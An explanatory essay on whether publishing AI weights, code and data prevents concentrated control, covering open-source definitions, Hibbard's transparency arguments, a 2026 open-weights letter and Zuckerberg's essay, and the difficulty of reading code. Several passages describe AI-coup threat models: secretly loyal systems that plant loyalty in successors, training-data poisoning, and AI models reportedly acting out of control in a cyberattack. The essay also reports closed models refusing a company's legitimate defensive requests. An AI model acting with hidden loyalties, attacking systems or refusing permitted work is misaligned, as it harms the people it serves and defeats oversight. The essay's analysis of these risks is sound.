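# Does publishing advanced AI systems prevent concentrated control, and how much does published code reveal?

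## What can be published, and what concentrated control means

Companies and public bodies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much of it to publish. Some keep the whole system on their own computers and sell access over the internet. A few publish nearly everything they used online, where anyone can copy, run, change and share it. Most open releases fall somewhere in between.

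The argument over which of these is better for society predates today's AI systems. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, made a case for open-source AI in 2008, and part of the argument since then has been about power. Supporters of openness say that a few people will find it harder to keep control of an AI system if anyone can inspect, copy and change it. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone understands a complicated system, even when they are free to read it. Others think that power belongs to whoever controls the computing hardware, regardless of who has the code, or that spreading control is itself dangerous.

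"Open" can mean that a developer published the program that trained a model, the trained model itself, or the text it learned from, which are useful for different things. "Control" can mean that only one party has the system, that one firm rents it to everyone else, or that the system secretly serves someone's interests.

### How training produces a model

Nearly all advanced AI systems are neural networks, which turn their input into numbers and put them through many layers of simple arithmetic. At each step, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums on. (Weights are also called "parameters", though that term is slightly broader.) If someone changes the weights, the same program gives different answers. In a language model, the input is text, and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or piece of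 a word that might come next.

A model's weights start out as random values, and training adjusts them. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis of why firms release their models, describes the main stage of training, called pre-training. The model works through a vast amount of text, often tens of terabytes, and at each point predicts the next word from the words before it.

A single step goes roughly like this. The training program feeds in "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris", the word that really does come next, a probability *p* of 0.2. The program scores the error as *L* = −ln *p*, which here is about 1.61 (a perfect prediction would score 0). It then works out, for every weight *w* in the network, how much the error would change if that weight went up a little. This is the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w*. Finally it shifts each weight slightly in the direction that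 lowers the error:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The symbol η stands for the learning rate, a small number the developer picks. If ∂*L*/∂*w* is 0.5 for some weight and η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.005. Afterward the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.21, and the error falls to about 1.56. Real training averages over many passages at once and repeats the step very many times. By the end, the weights hold the regularities that helped with prediction, including grammar, many facts and a fair amount of programming.

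Developers then train the model further on more selective material, so that it follows instructions, answers politely and turns down certain requests. This stage is called post-training. Fine-tuning is much the same operation, whoever does it. It means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves.

People write the training program and can read it, but the program produces a file of numbers. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, that file holds hundreds of billions of values and can take up several hundred gigabytes, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* in the newsletter aicentral. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion values.

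The comparison with ordinary software starts to mislead here. Someone with the source code of a word processor (its human-readable instructions) can usually turn it into a working program on a laptop, but someone with only the training code of a language model still has to make the model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* therefore treats the weights, rather than the training code, as the key to practical use.

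### The parts a developer can publish or keep

Anyone who receives training code, the program just described, can read the method, and can also train a model if they have data and enough hardware. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts that Meta released the code for training and running its first LLaMA model without the trained weights, which later leaked. The paper estimated that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups had the computing resources at the time to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

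Inference code loads the model's weights and runs the model on new input. Anyone who has the weights can use it to get answers from the model. It is the easiest part to replace, because inference code written by other people works as well as the developer's own.

Anyone with the weights can run, copy and fine-tune the model. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, users can therefore host the model privately without sending data back to its maker, adapt it to particular tasks, and rely on a version that the maker can't alter or withdraw. They do have to pay for the computing.

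Training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. A recipient can search it to find out what the model was and was not trained on, or use it to train another model.

The training recipe covers the choices that the code leaves open: the data sources and their proportions, how the developer cleaned and labelled the data, the learning rate, the order of training, and the post-training method. Someone with the recipe, code, data and hardware can make something close to the original without guessing at these choices. Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Outsiders can use them to look for the point at which a behaviour first appeared.

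A company that offers a model as a service usually puts hidden instructions ahead of each conversation, screens requests and answers with separate filters, and monitors accounts for misuse. Anyone who received the instructions and filters could see what the company tells its model before the user types anything, and whether a given refusal comes from the model or from the layer around it. Developers deliberately combine protections from training, the deployed service and later monitoring, which *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Only the protections from training are included in the weights. A person chatting with a company's product is therefore using a different system from someone running the same company's model at home, even when the weights are identical.

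Other sources divide the list differently. *AI openness* summarizes an OECD primer as having three layers (code, documentation and data), with the weights under data. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, a later OECD paper for the G7 counts safety tools and computing resources among the things that openness makes available. All of these items except computing resources are files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

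### Open weights and open-source AI

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full recipe. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, does not accept calling such a model "open source", though many people do. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI that sets out what else is required.

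The definition starts with four freedoms taken from free software: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People can do little with the freedom to modify a system unless they have it in a workable form, so the developer must also supply the "preferred form" for making changes. This consists of the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system (including the data-filtering code and the settings), and what the Initiative calls data information. That information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

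Data information, the contested part, is a description of the training data. The developer must describe all the data, including anything it cannot share, and explain where it came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the public data and any data available from others, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The Initiative's explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, goes somewhat further and includes all legally shareable training data among the things needed to modify a system.

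In its slides on the definition, OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices in public bodies and companies, gives medical data as one reason not to require the whole dataset. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, so a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on them. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, defended the compromise on similar grounds and acknowledged that some people would dislike it. But "substantially equivalent" is a weaker standard than "the same", and nobody can search a description of a dataset for a particular document.

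Open weights alone fall well short even of the compromise. The Open Source Initiative points out that outsiders who have only the weights cannot repeat the training or find the stage at which a bias was introduced, and it expects their contributions to amount to "superficial fine-tuning". The Initiative is promoting its own label here, and "superficial" is debatable, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a good deal, but its narrower point about repeating the training holds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, where he says that anyone with the weights can adapt a model but not rebuild it.

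Downloadable models may also come with licence conditions. The Japanese trade site @IT (2026), summarising a September 2026 survey of open-weight models by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. It is unclear how enforceable such licences are, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights.

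In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative's stricter definition requires. It reported this the next month in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report prints ten points as "the OSI definition", but they come from the Initiative's older definition for software (free redistribution, no discrimination against fields of endeavour, and so on), which doesn't mention training data. The finding about data recipes must therefore rest on the 2024 definition.

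Complete releases do exist, although none of the sixteen in Mozilla's sample qualifies. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, opens the same publication with the example of a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. OSPO Alliance's slides list Pythia, Amber and OLMo as examples of open-source AI, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. Marcus also mentions OLMo, along with Nvidia's Nemotron. Mozilla's sample does show that a release can be prominent and pass for open without its data and training code. Most arguments about open AI in 2026 are about releases of weights, and Mozilla itself uses "open" in that sense unless it says otherwise.

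### Three forms of concentrated control

Control of AI is concentrated when a few people or organizations decide what advanced AI does and who may use it. They can gain this control in more than one way.

The most dramatic versions of concentrated control come from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. They argue that coups have always needed people to carry the guns and keep the offices running, and those people can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. In one of the three routes they describe, a head of state or a general replaces human personnel with AI systems that openly obey him and nobody else. The other two bear more directly on publication.

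One is exclusive access, where senior people in an AI company or a government are the only users of systems that far outdo humans at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen quickly once AI does most of the research that produces better AI, because a project with a modest lead could then pull far ahead while its newest systems were still in internal use. The people with access could first use their advantage to gather more power, until a coup became feasible.

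Advocates of publication propose to prevent concentrated control by widening access, so that no small group has the capability to itself. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing, but they mean that AI projects should share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, which is much narrower than letting anyone download the weights.

Dependence on a supplier is much more common. Other people can use the capability, but only on the supplier's terms. The supplier can raise the price, change the model, retire it, or decline to serve a customer or a kind of request. According to @IT, Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's downloadable models, came under cyber attack in 2026 and turned to closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their built-in safeguards blocked its requests. It ended up using GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.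 The refusals came from the suppliers' general rules, which Hugging Face had no say in, and nobody had singled it out.

Firms that publish weights also change their terms. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. Moonshot AI attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. According to Mozilla's figures, DeepSeek raised its list prices for model output in August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

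The proposed remedy is to let customers leave a supplier and keep a copy of the model. A customer who holds the weights can keep running their current version, on their own or rented machines, whatever the supplier decides about prices or the next version. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes this freedom from a particular vendor as the immediate value of open weights. It also cautions that when a developer withholds data and code, the developer's design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

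An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. This is a separate problem from who holds the system. Davidson and colleagues imagine the leaders of an AI project building in such a loyalty on purpose. In their example, a fleet of autonomous military robots passes its security tests, enters service with the armed forces, and later carries out a coup for the people who made it. Davidson and colleagues also worry that if AI systems do most of the work of building the next generation, a secretly loyal system could plant the same loyalty in its successors, with few humans in a position to notice.

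No one has shown an AI system with that kind of loyalty operating in the real world, but a cruder form of tampering seems easy. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough to let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour later with a particular prompt. This is far from making a system secretly serve someone over time. It still matters for publication, because the cause is in the training data, which people who have only the weights can't see.

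A system could be on every computer in a country and still work for one person, so access and private copies are not meant to address hidden loyalty. The proposed remedy is for outsiders to inspect what the developer published and find the loyalty before it does harm. Supporters disagree about what must be public. According to *AI openness*, the weights are enough for independent experts to evaluate a model's risks, biases and vulnerabilities, but the Open Source Initiative doubts that anyone can fully audit a system without the data and code. Davidson and colleagues call for audits for secret loyalties, which a developer could arrange with chosen auditors without publishing anything.

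| Form of concentrated control | What the few can do | Remedy that publication is said to offer | Parts the remedy draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive possession | Use a capability that nobody else has | Wider access | Weights and code to run them |
| Dependence on a supplier | Change the terms or cut off a service that others rely on | The ability to leave with a copy | Weights, code to run them, and a licence that allows it |
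| Hidden loyalty | Have a system serve them in secret while others use it | Inspection | Weights at least; on the stricter view also training code, data and recipe |

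## The case that publication spreads power

### Hibbard's argument from accountability

Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) was a short paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly any intellectual task a person can. He assumed that people would build machines far more intelligent than themselves this century. He expected these machines to do every job better than human workers, making their owners rich while nearly everyone else lost their income. People would also be able to buy extensions to their own brains, and those who couldn't afford good ones would be shut out of politics because they could no longer understand what the most intelligent people and machines were discussing. Writers at the time mostly described the danger as AI against humanity, but Hibbard thought it was also important to stop a small group of humans from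 using AI to take dictatorial control over the rest.

Hibbard's main argument for openness rests on the legal and economic idea of an agent, an expert who makes decisions on other people's behalf, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. Any agent may be tempted to serve himself at the expense of the people he represents, and the usual protection is transparency, which lets those people see what the agent decides and in what circumstances. Hibbard says that the designers of superhuman AI, and the officials and executives who control the money for it, are agents of all humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everybody so deeply. Neither the law nor public opinion saw them that way in 2008. Once both do, he argues, preventing corruption will require transparency, including an open source design.

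Hibbard spends little time on that last step. A voter who suspects a minister of corruption wants to see the minister's decisions and bank accounts. For an AI company, the equivalent would be contracts, minutes and records of who gave which orders, none of which are in the source code. But a company could also build its own interests into the system, and minutes might not reveal this. An open design is therefore a reasonable part of transparency but can't be all of it. Hibbard doesn't claim that publication would be enough by itself, since he wants law and public opinion to change first.

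Secrecy has arguably served humanity well with nuclear and biological weapons, but Hibbard thinks AI is different. An elite that holds such weapons has good reason not to use them, because doing so would destroy productive capacity and the elite's own legitimacy. Using AI selfishly would destroy nothing and make the elite more powerful, and the elite could also use it to prevent anyone else from developing the same technology. If he is right, the restraint that has mostly worked for weapons would be missing for AI.

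Hibbard's second argument for publication is that many people will find more errors than a few. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed designing an AI that people could prove would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. The AI researcher Shane Legg answered with a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about the AI's intentions. Hibbard sides with Legg because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof about its intentions requires a proof about what it can achieve there. If no guarantee is possible, the next best thing is to publish the design so that as many intelligent people as possible can examine it for flaws. If Yudkowsky is right and a proof is possible, publication still helps, because outsiders need to check the proof for mistakes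 and check that the real system meets its conditions.

The third argument is political. Hibbard expects a fierce public debate about AI and thinks an open design would set a cooperative tone, because people would know that they and experts they trust had a part in the decisions.

Hibbard's evidence for the good effects of openness comes from his own software. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he describes as the first open source system for three-dimensional visualization, and he later released two more open source systems. None of his fears about releasing Vis5D came true. Users were generous and the mailing lists never had a flame war, whereas a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust and technical problems. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. It is also relevant mainly to the argument about cooperation, because Vis5D could not have helped anyone seize a country,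 and Hibbard worries about how people behave when the stakes are enormous.

He recognises that malicious or incompetent people could use open source AI, but expects well-meaning developers and democratic governments to stay ahead of them.

### Oversight of a few systems, or many systems

Hibbard returned to the subject eight years later in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written with several co-authors, including Ben Goertzel, who had founded the open source AGI project OpenCog. They asked readers to sign a petition for AI development that is as open as possible. They wanted AI to be something humanity does for itself, rather than something small groups impose on everyone else.

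The article calls for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. Openness about how it works would let computer scientists everywhere look for vulnerabilities, as programmers already do with Linux, the open source operating system. Openness would also bring in people from more cultures and professions than any one company could hire. Developers in poorer countries could adapt the technology to local needs without waiting for a foreign company to find a way to profit there.

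Openness about how AI is used is meant to counter hidden persuasion. Many internet companies give their services away and earn money from advertisers and political campaigns. Goertzel and colleagues expected that once AI could converse as well as a person, such a company could slip its clients' messages into ordinary conversation, and that people could resist only if they knew about it. They also hoped that knowledge of military uses would build pressure for treaties.

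Source code helps much more with the first kind of transparency than with the second, since a company's deals with advertisers aren't in its code. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to connect the two through the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen could misrepresent what its engine software did because the software was a trade secret. This is a good example for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the instructions that carry out the deception.

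In the same reply, Hibbard predicted "a world shaped by a few large AIs", which is awkward for later supporters of openness. Some people expected that if AI improved slowly, there would be many AIs of roughly equal power. Hibbard argued that human-level AI would at first need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that the leaders would then pull further ahead, because more intelligence brings more money, which buys more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could oversee those few AIs, and he did not expect it to make everyone equally powerful.

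Some people who shared Hibbard's aims disagreed with his methods. When he asked for help publicising the petition in the online discussion *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna replied that transparency about what AI does and how it works was very important, but that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. She thought the petition should not have combined the two. Her position is coherent, because a company could open its system to inspectors without giving everyone a copy, and Hibbard's argument from agency doesn't rule that out. His objection is that the public shouldn't have to trust anyone's good intentions.

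Hibbard held to that position the following year, when he refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 commitments for developing AI well, drawn up by a group of researchers. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017) objects that the list did not require developers to disclose the purpose and means of advanced systems, which left the public relying on "technology elites" to interpret vague promises. To reassure people who feared that published algorithms would help criminals, Hibbard quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu: "Data is the defensible barrier, not algorithms." But if algorithms give criminals little, they also give little to a university or a small country that wants its own system, so the quotation weakens the case that publication spreads power, even though it supports publication as a means of oversight.

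By 2019, Hibbard thought power lay with whoever controls the servers that collect and analyse people's data. *We Need AI Transparency* (Hibbard, 2019) calls for everyone to have a right to know the algorithms those servers run. He allowed that national security might need an exception, but never for a system that interacts with the public. That is a large exception for someone worried about dictatorship, because it could cover the military systems most useful in a coup.

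A few months before the petition, OpenAI's founders made a different case for spreading AI. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents. The founders believed AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That is the wording on OpenAI's website now. The sentence ends "as is possible safely" in the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on launch day, and in the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

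OpenAI's founders asked over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones, according to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023). They decided on the large number because the systems would check one another, much as people join together to stop criminals. Elon Musk took this as the reason to make OpenAI's source code available to everyone. Sam Altman, another founder, made the same comparison in an interview quoted by Elektor Magazine. He thought "many, many AIs" would be more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than one AI vastly more powerful than everything else. Musk also told a court in 2026 that he had wanted a counterweight to Google, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*.

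None of this requires anyone to read the code. Hibbard wanted the public to oversee a few powerful systems, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted many systems, so that no single one would need as much oversight.

Their commitment to publishing was weaker than the name suggested. Goertzel warned early on, on his web page about open AI, that OpenAI had not committed itself to openness for the long term. OpenAI (2024) later released an email in which Ilya Sutskever, its research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had reason to pick a favourable one, but the wording is hard to read as anything other than a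 plan to share less. In a later version of its mission, OpenAI promises to distribute the benefits of AGI widely and evenly, but no longer the AI itself. People can receive those benefits from a service that one company controls without gaining any way to check that company's power.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

By 2026 the dispute was about weights, and it had become urgent because American officials were discussing whether to limit access to Chinese models. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some tests. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government on 22 July to oppose a ban. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published another letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive,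 Jensen Huang, promoted.

The signatories first argue that if many organisations can build on an advanced model without training their own, they can compete with its maker and with each other, which lowers prices and keeps the gains from ending up "in a few hands". The effect also extends to cloud services, chips and applications.

They also argue that open weights free customers from depending on one provider and let them keep the knowledge and capabilities they build up.

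The safety argument for publication is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks used the same two or three services, a breach or hidden defect in one could affect many institutions at once, and outsiders might not be able to see what had gone wrong. Open models let more people test for faults and build protections.

Supporters of publication had a recent example in the cyberattack on Hugging Face. According to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva, the attackers were OpenAI's own models acting out of control, and Anthropic's closed model, Fable 5, failed to help because it couldn't tell that Hugging Face was defending itself. Both companies are leading suppliers of closed models.

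The argument about single points of failure is only partly right. Holding the weights protects a user if the supplier goes down, changes its terms or refuses to help, but not if the model has a defect, because every copy has the same defect. A company that runs a closed model can correct it for all its customers at once, whereas each holder of an open model has to install the correction. The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

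Most of the signatories stand to gain from open-weight models. Nvidia sells the processors that run AI models, whoever made them. Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing, Hugging Face hosts the downloads, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want to avoid frontier prices. When a model is free or cheap, customers have more to spend on the hardware and services they use with it. Some other signatories, such as Mistral and Meta, release open-weight models themselves.

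Companies with a different business soon joined the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI then signed (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 names, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared datasets and computing, but it doesn't commit any signatory to publish a model.

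These interests don't make the argument wrong, since a company can profit from something that also spreads power. But the many signatures from companies that sell hardware, hosting and software mostly reflect their business interests and add little to the reasons in the letter.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published the most ambitious recent version of this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He begins by claiming that no single superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond human ability, could be good for everybody. People want different things and make different trade-offs, so any one system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. In his view, more time and better engineering wouldn't help, because people would still disagree.

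He therefore proposes to distribute superintelligence as widely as possible and let people with competing interests check each other, as they do under democratic institutions. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money behind it. He says the same about cybersecurity and business, where a capability that would be dangerous if one person had it makes everyone better off when it is shared by all. On this view, the most dangerous thing a leading laboratory could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, since no other system could then check it.

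Little of this plan depends on publication. Zuckerberg mostly describes a service in which Meta would run a personal agent for each of billions of people, with a free version and a private mode that even Meta can't see into. He promises only to resume releasing "some" models as open source. Meta would still own the machines, set the terms and decide which models to release. He accepts that no one person should make such decisions alone and says Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases, but he also describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company".

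Meta's own policy has moved back and forth. As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, it began releasing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023, which gave it influence over what other developers built while rivals earned more by selling access. Over the year before August 2026 it mixed open releases with proprietary ones, and it kept the weights of Muse Spark, its new leading model, to itself. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models for laptops, and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Nolan suggests several commercial reasons for the return. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, investors wanted reassurance, and openness gave the company a political argument for government support. (The essay asks Washington to ease restrictions on training data.)

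Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026 with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear that the new release is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta says it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers connected together. The two computers have about a terabyte of memory in total, or roughly 1.25 bytes per parameter. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free.

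Muse Spark Open is a better test of Meta's sincerity than the essay, because nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded. But Meta can still keep its next model closed, as it did after Llama. Relying on Meta to spread power therefore means relying on a few people there, who decide again with each model whether to publish it.

### The premises, and the move from source code to weights

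Hibbard, the founders of OpenAI, the signatories of the letter and Zuckerberg do not all make the same argument. Put together, their case has these premises:

1. A few people with sole control of very capable AI could dominate everyone else.
2. The people who build such AI act on behalf of everyone it affects, and they will behave better if others can check on them.
3. Publishing the system lets outsiders do the checking.
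4. Enough outsiders will look, and they will find serious faults and hidden purposes.
5. Outsiders who object to what the makers do can take a copy and go their own way.
6. When many people have capable AI, they keep one another in check, so that no one can dominate.

The arguments all start from premise 1 and conclude that publishing advanced AI makes concentrated control less likely. Hibbard argues that publication allows oversight (premises 2 to 4), but his argument also requires governments to act on what outsiders find. The 2026 letter relies mainly on premise 5 and partly on premise 4. OpenAI's founders and Zuckerberg rely on premise 6.

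When Hibbard wrote, publishing a system meant publishing an "open source design", which he assumed people could read. He wanted outsiders to compare the system with the conditions of a mathematical proof. In 2026, companies publish weights, which are produced by training rather than designed line by line. This change affects some of the premises much more than others.

Premises 1 and 2 don't depend on what a company publishes. But the letter's signatories hardly use premise 2. They write about customers and competitors and leave out the idea that AI companies owe something to all of humanity.

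Premise 3 is weaker for weights than for code. A programmer with Volkswagen's source code could have looked for the instructions behind the deception, but a file of weights contains no such instructions. Outsiders who have the weights can run the model as often as they like, try unusual inputs and study its internal numbers. This is more than a company's customers can do, but it is still testing the system rather than reading it. Weights also don't show what a company uses its model for. If a chatbot recommended an advertiser's products because of hidden instructions on the company's servers, a downloaded copy of the model wouldn't contain those instructions. The 2016 petitioners feared this kind of persuasion, and open weights do little to address it.

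Whether premise 4 holds depends on how well testing can replace reading. Supporters' main precedent is open source software, but programmers found faults in Linux by reading and repairing code, so its record doesn't automatically apply to weights.

The change strengthens premise 5, because someone who takes a copy of the weights doesn't have to train the model first. For a customer who wants to leave a supplier, the case is now stronger than the one Hibbard made.

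Premise 6 is about who has capable systems and how capable they are, so examining code or weights can't establish whether it is true. Zuckerberg's version of the case depends on this premise, but Hibbard, the first advocate of open source AI, thought it was false because he expected a few large AIs to dominate even with openness.

### What the superintelligent lawyer assumes

Zuckerberg's thought experiment is the clearest defence of premise 6. It compares a world where one person has the lawyer with a world where everyone has the same lawyer, and the second is obviously fairer. But in the world his essay describes, everyone has a lawyer and some lawyers are better than others.

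The amount of compute people can use to run a model is one source of inequality. Zuckerberg plans to give everyone a free version and to auction extra compute to those who want more. In the same essay, he argues that police and other defenders will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, a rich litigant who buys more compute would have an advantage over a poorer opponent.

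Suppose two neighbours go to court over a boundary with the same model, and one can pay for an hour of its work while the other can pay for a thousand. If the deciding document turns up in the first hour, the other 999 hours add almost nothing. But if each tenfold increase in running time makes a legal argument noticeably better, the richer neighbour gets that improvement three times over. The thought experiment works only for disputes of the first kind, and Zuckerberg gives no reason to expect that most disputes will be like that.

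He could fairly answer that the comparison should be with today's courts, where the poorer neighbour may have no lawyer at all. A very good free lawyer would be a large improvement, even against a better one. That seems right for court cases, because competent arguments from both sides help a judge decide on the merits. The answer is weaker where only relative strength counts. Two shops competing for the same customers, or two factions competing for control of a government, gain nothing from both becoming cleverer if one is still well ahead.

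Some people will also have better models than the public. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more advanced models "in some cases", and he wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models before their public release. He also writes that a lead of even two months over competitors is "incredibly valuable". If that is true in business, a company that publishes a model some months after building its successor keeps a valuable lead over everyone who downloads it.

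Publication clearly matters to the thought experiment in one kind of case, when a customer wants to sue Meta. If Meta runs her superintelligent lawyer as a service, it could change the model, withdraw it or give it new instructions, and she might never know. If she runs a downloaded copy on a machine that Meta doesn't own, Meta can't change her lawyer during the trial, though it may still bring a better one.

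## The case that source code gives little understanding

A customer who sues Meta with her own copy of its superintelligent lawyer is safe from remote changes, but she still doesn't know whether Meta trained the lawyer to go easy on Meta. Hibbard's answer was that she, or somebody she trusts, could examine the published design. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. First, large programs are too big and tangled for readers to understand, even when people wrote every line by hand. Second, a neural network's source code, even when it is short, reveals very little about what training has made the network do. More readers or better tools could solve the first problem and still leave the second.

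### Why reading a large program is hard

Someone can know what every line of a program does and still not know what the program will do. Suppose one part of a hospital's system calculates infants' doses from adult ones, and another part, written by a different team, rounds every dose to the nearest milligram. Each part does its own job correctly, but together they can reduce a dose of 0.4 milligrams to zero. To find the fault, a reader has to consider both parts together. A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and the reader has to find out which of them interact, even though most don't.

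A program's behaviour also depends on things outside the program. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, points out that the same line of code can do radically different things depending on the version of other software it relies on. A program may also behave differently at different times of day.

The reasons for a design are often missing from source code too. For example, a line might make the computer wait a twentieth of a second before it reads from a disk. A reader can see the wait, but not that a programmer added it years ago because one manufacturer's disks failed without it. If that programmer left no note, a newcomer can't tell whether the line is essential, obsolete or suspicious. Written explanations don't always help, because developers trust source code more than its documentation, according to research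 summarised in *Source Code Comprehension* (2023).

Even professionals spend much of their working time trying to understand programs. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) logged the computer activity of developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. They inferred from clicks, typing and mouse movements when someone was editing, navigating or trying to understand a program. The 78 developers spent about 58% of their 3,148 working hours on understanding. The share was smaller for senior developers than for junior ones, and larger for people maintaining a released product than for people building a new one. The researchers excluded one developer who had worked 96 hours in the two weeks; he was new to his team and was trying to get to know the project.

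Earlier estimates ranged from about 35% to 70%, but they came from weaker studies. The lowest came from a study of ten people working on assigned debugging tasks. The highest came from a study of 18 developers, which found that they spent only 5% of their time editing, but three PhD students supplied more than 85% of its data.

The developers Xia and colleagues studied were paid to work on these programs and had colleagues to ask. An outsider reading published code usually has neither advantage, so the 58% figure probably understates the effort an outsider would need. But the figure only measures effort. Reading code takes a lot of effort but isn't futile, since developers do eventually understand enough to repair and extend programs with millions of lines.

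The effort needed to understand source code depends on what "understand" means. In *GazePrinter* (2026), programmers said they needed anywhere from minutes to a year to understand an unfamiliar program. Some only wanted an overview, and others wanted to know the program well enough to change it. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) found that subjective ratings of how understandable code is agreed only weakly with experts' judgement. Asking readers what a program would output for a given input was a better measure. A reviewer's report that the published code was clear and looked fine therefore gives the public rather weak evidence.

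### How long it would take to read Linux

At 200 lines an hour, a program of 40 million lines takes 200,000 hours to read. Someone reading full-time, about 2,000 hours a year, would need 100 years.

These round numbers are close to real ones. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and connects other programs to the hardware. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, a blogger who signs as sk used four counting tools to measure a development version of the kernel in June 2026. It had 43.2 million lines in total, of which about 32.4 million were code and the rest were mostly comments and blank lines.

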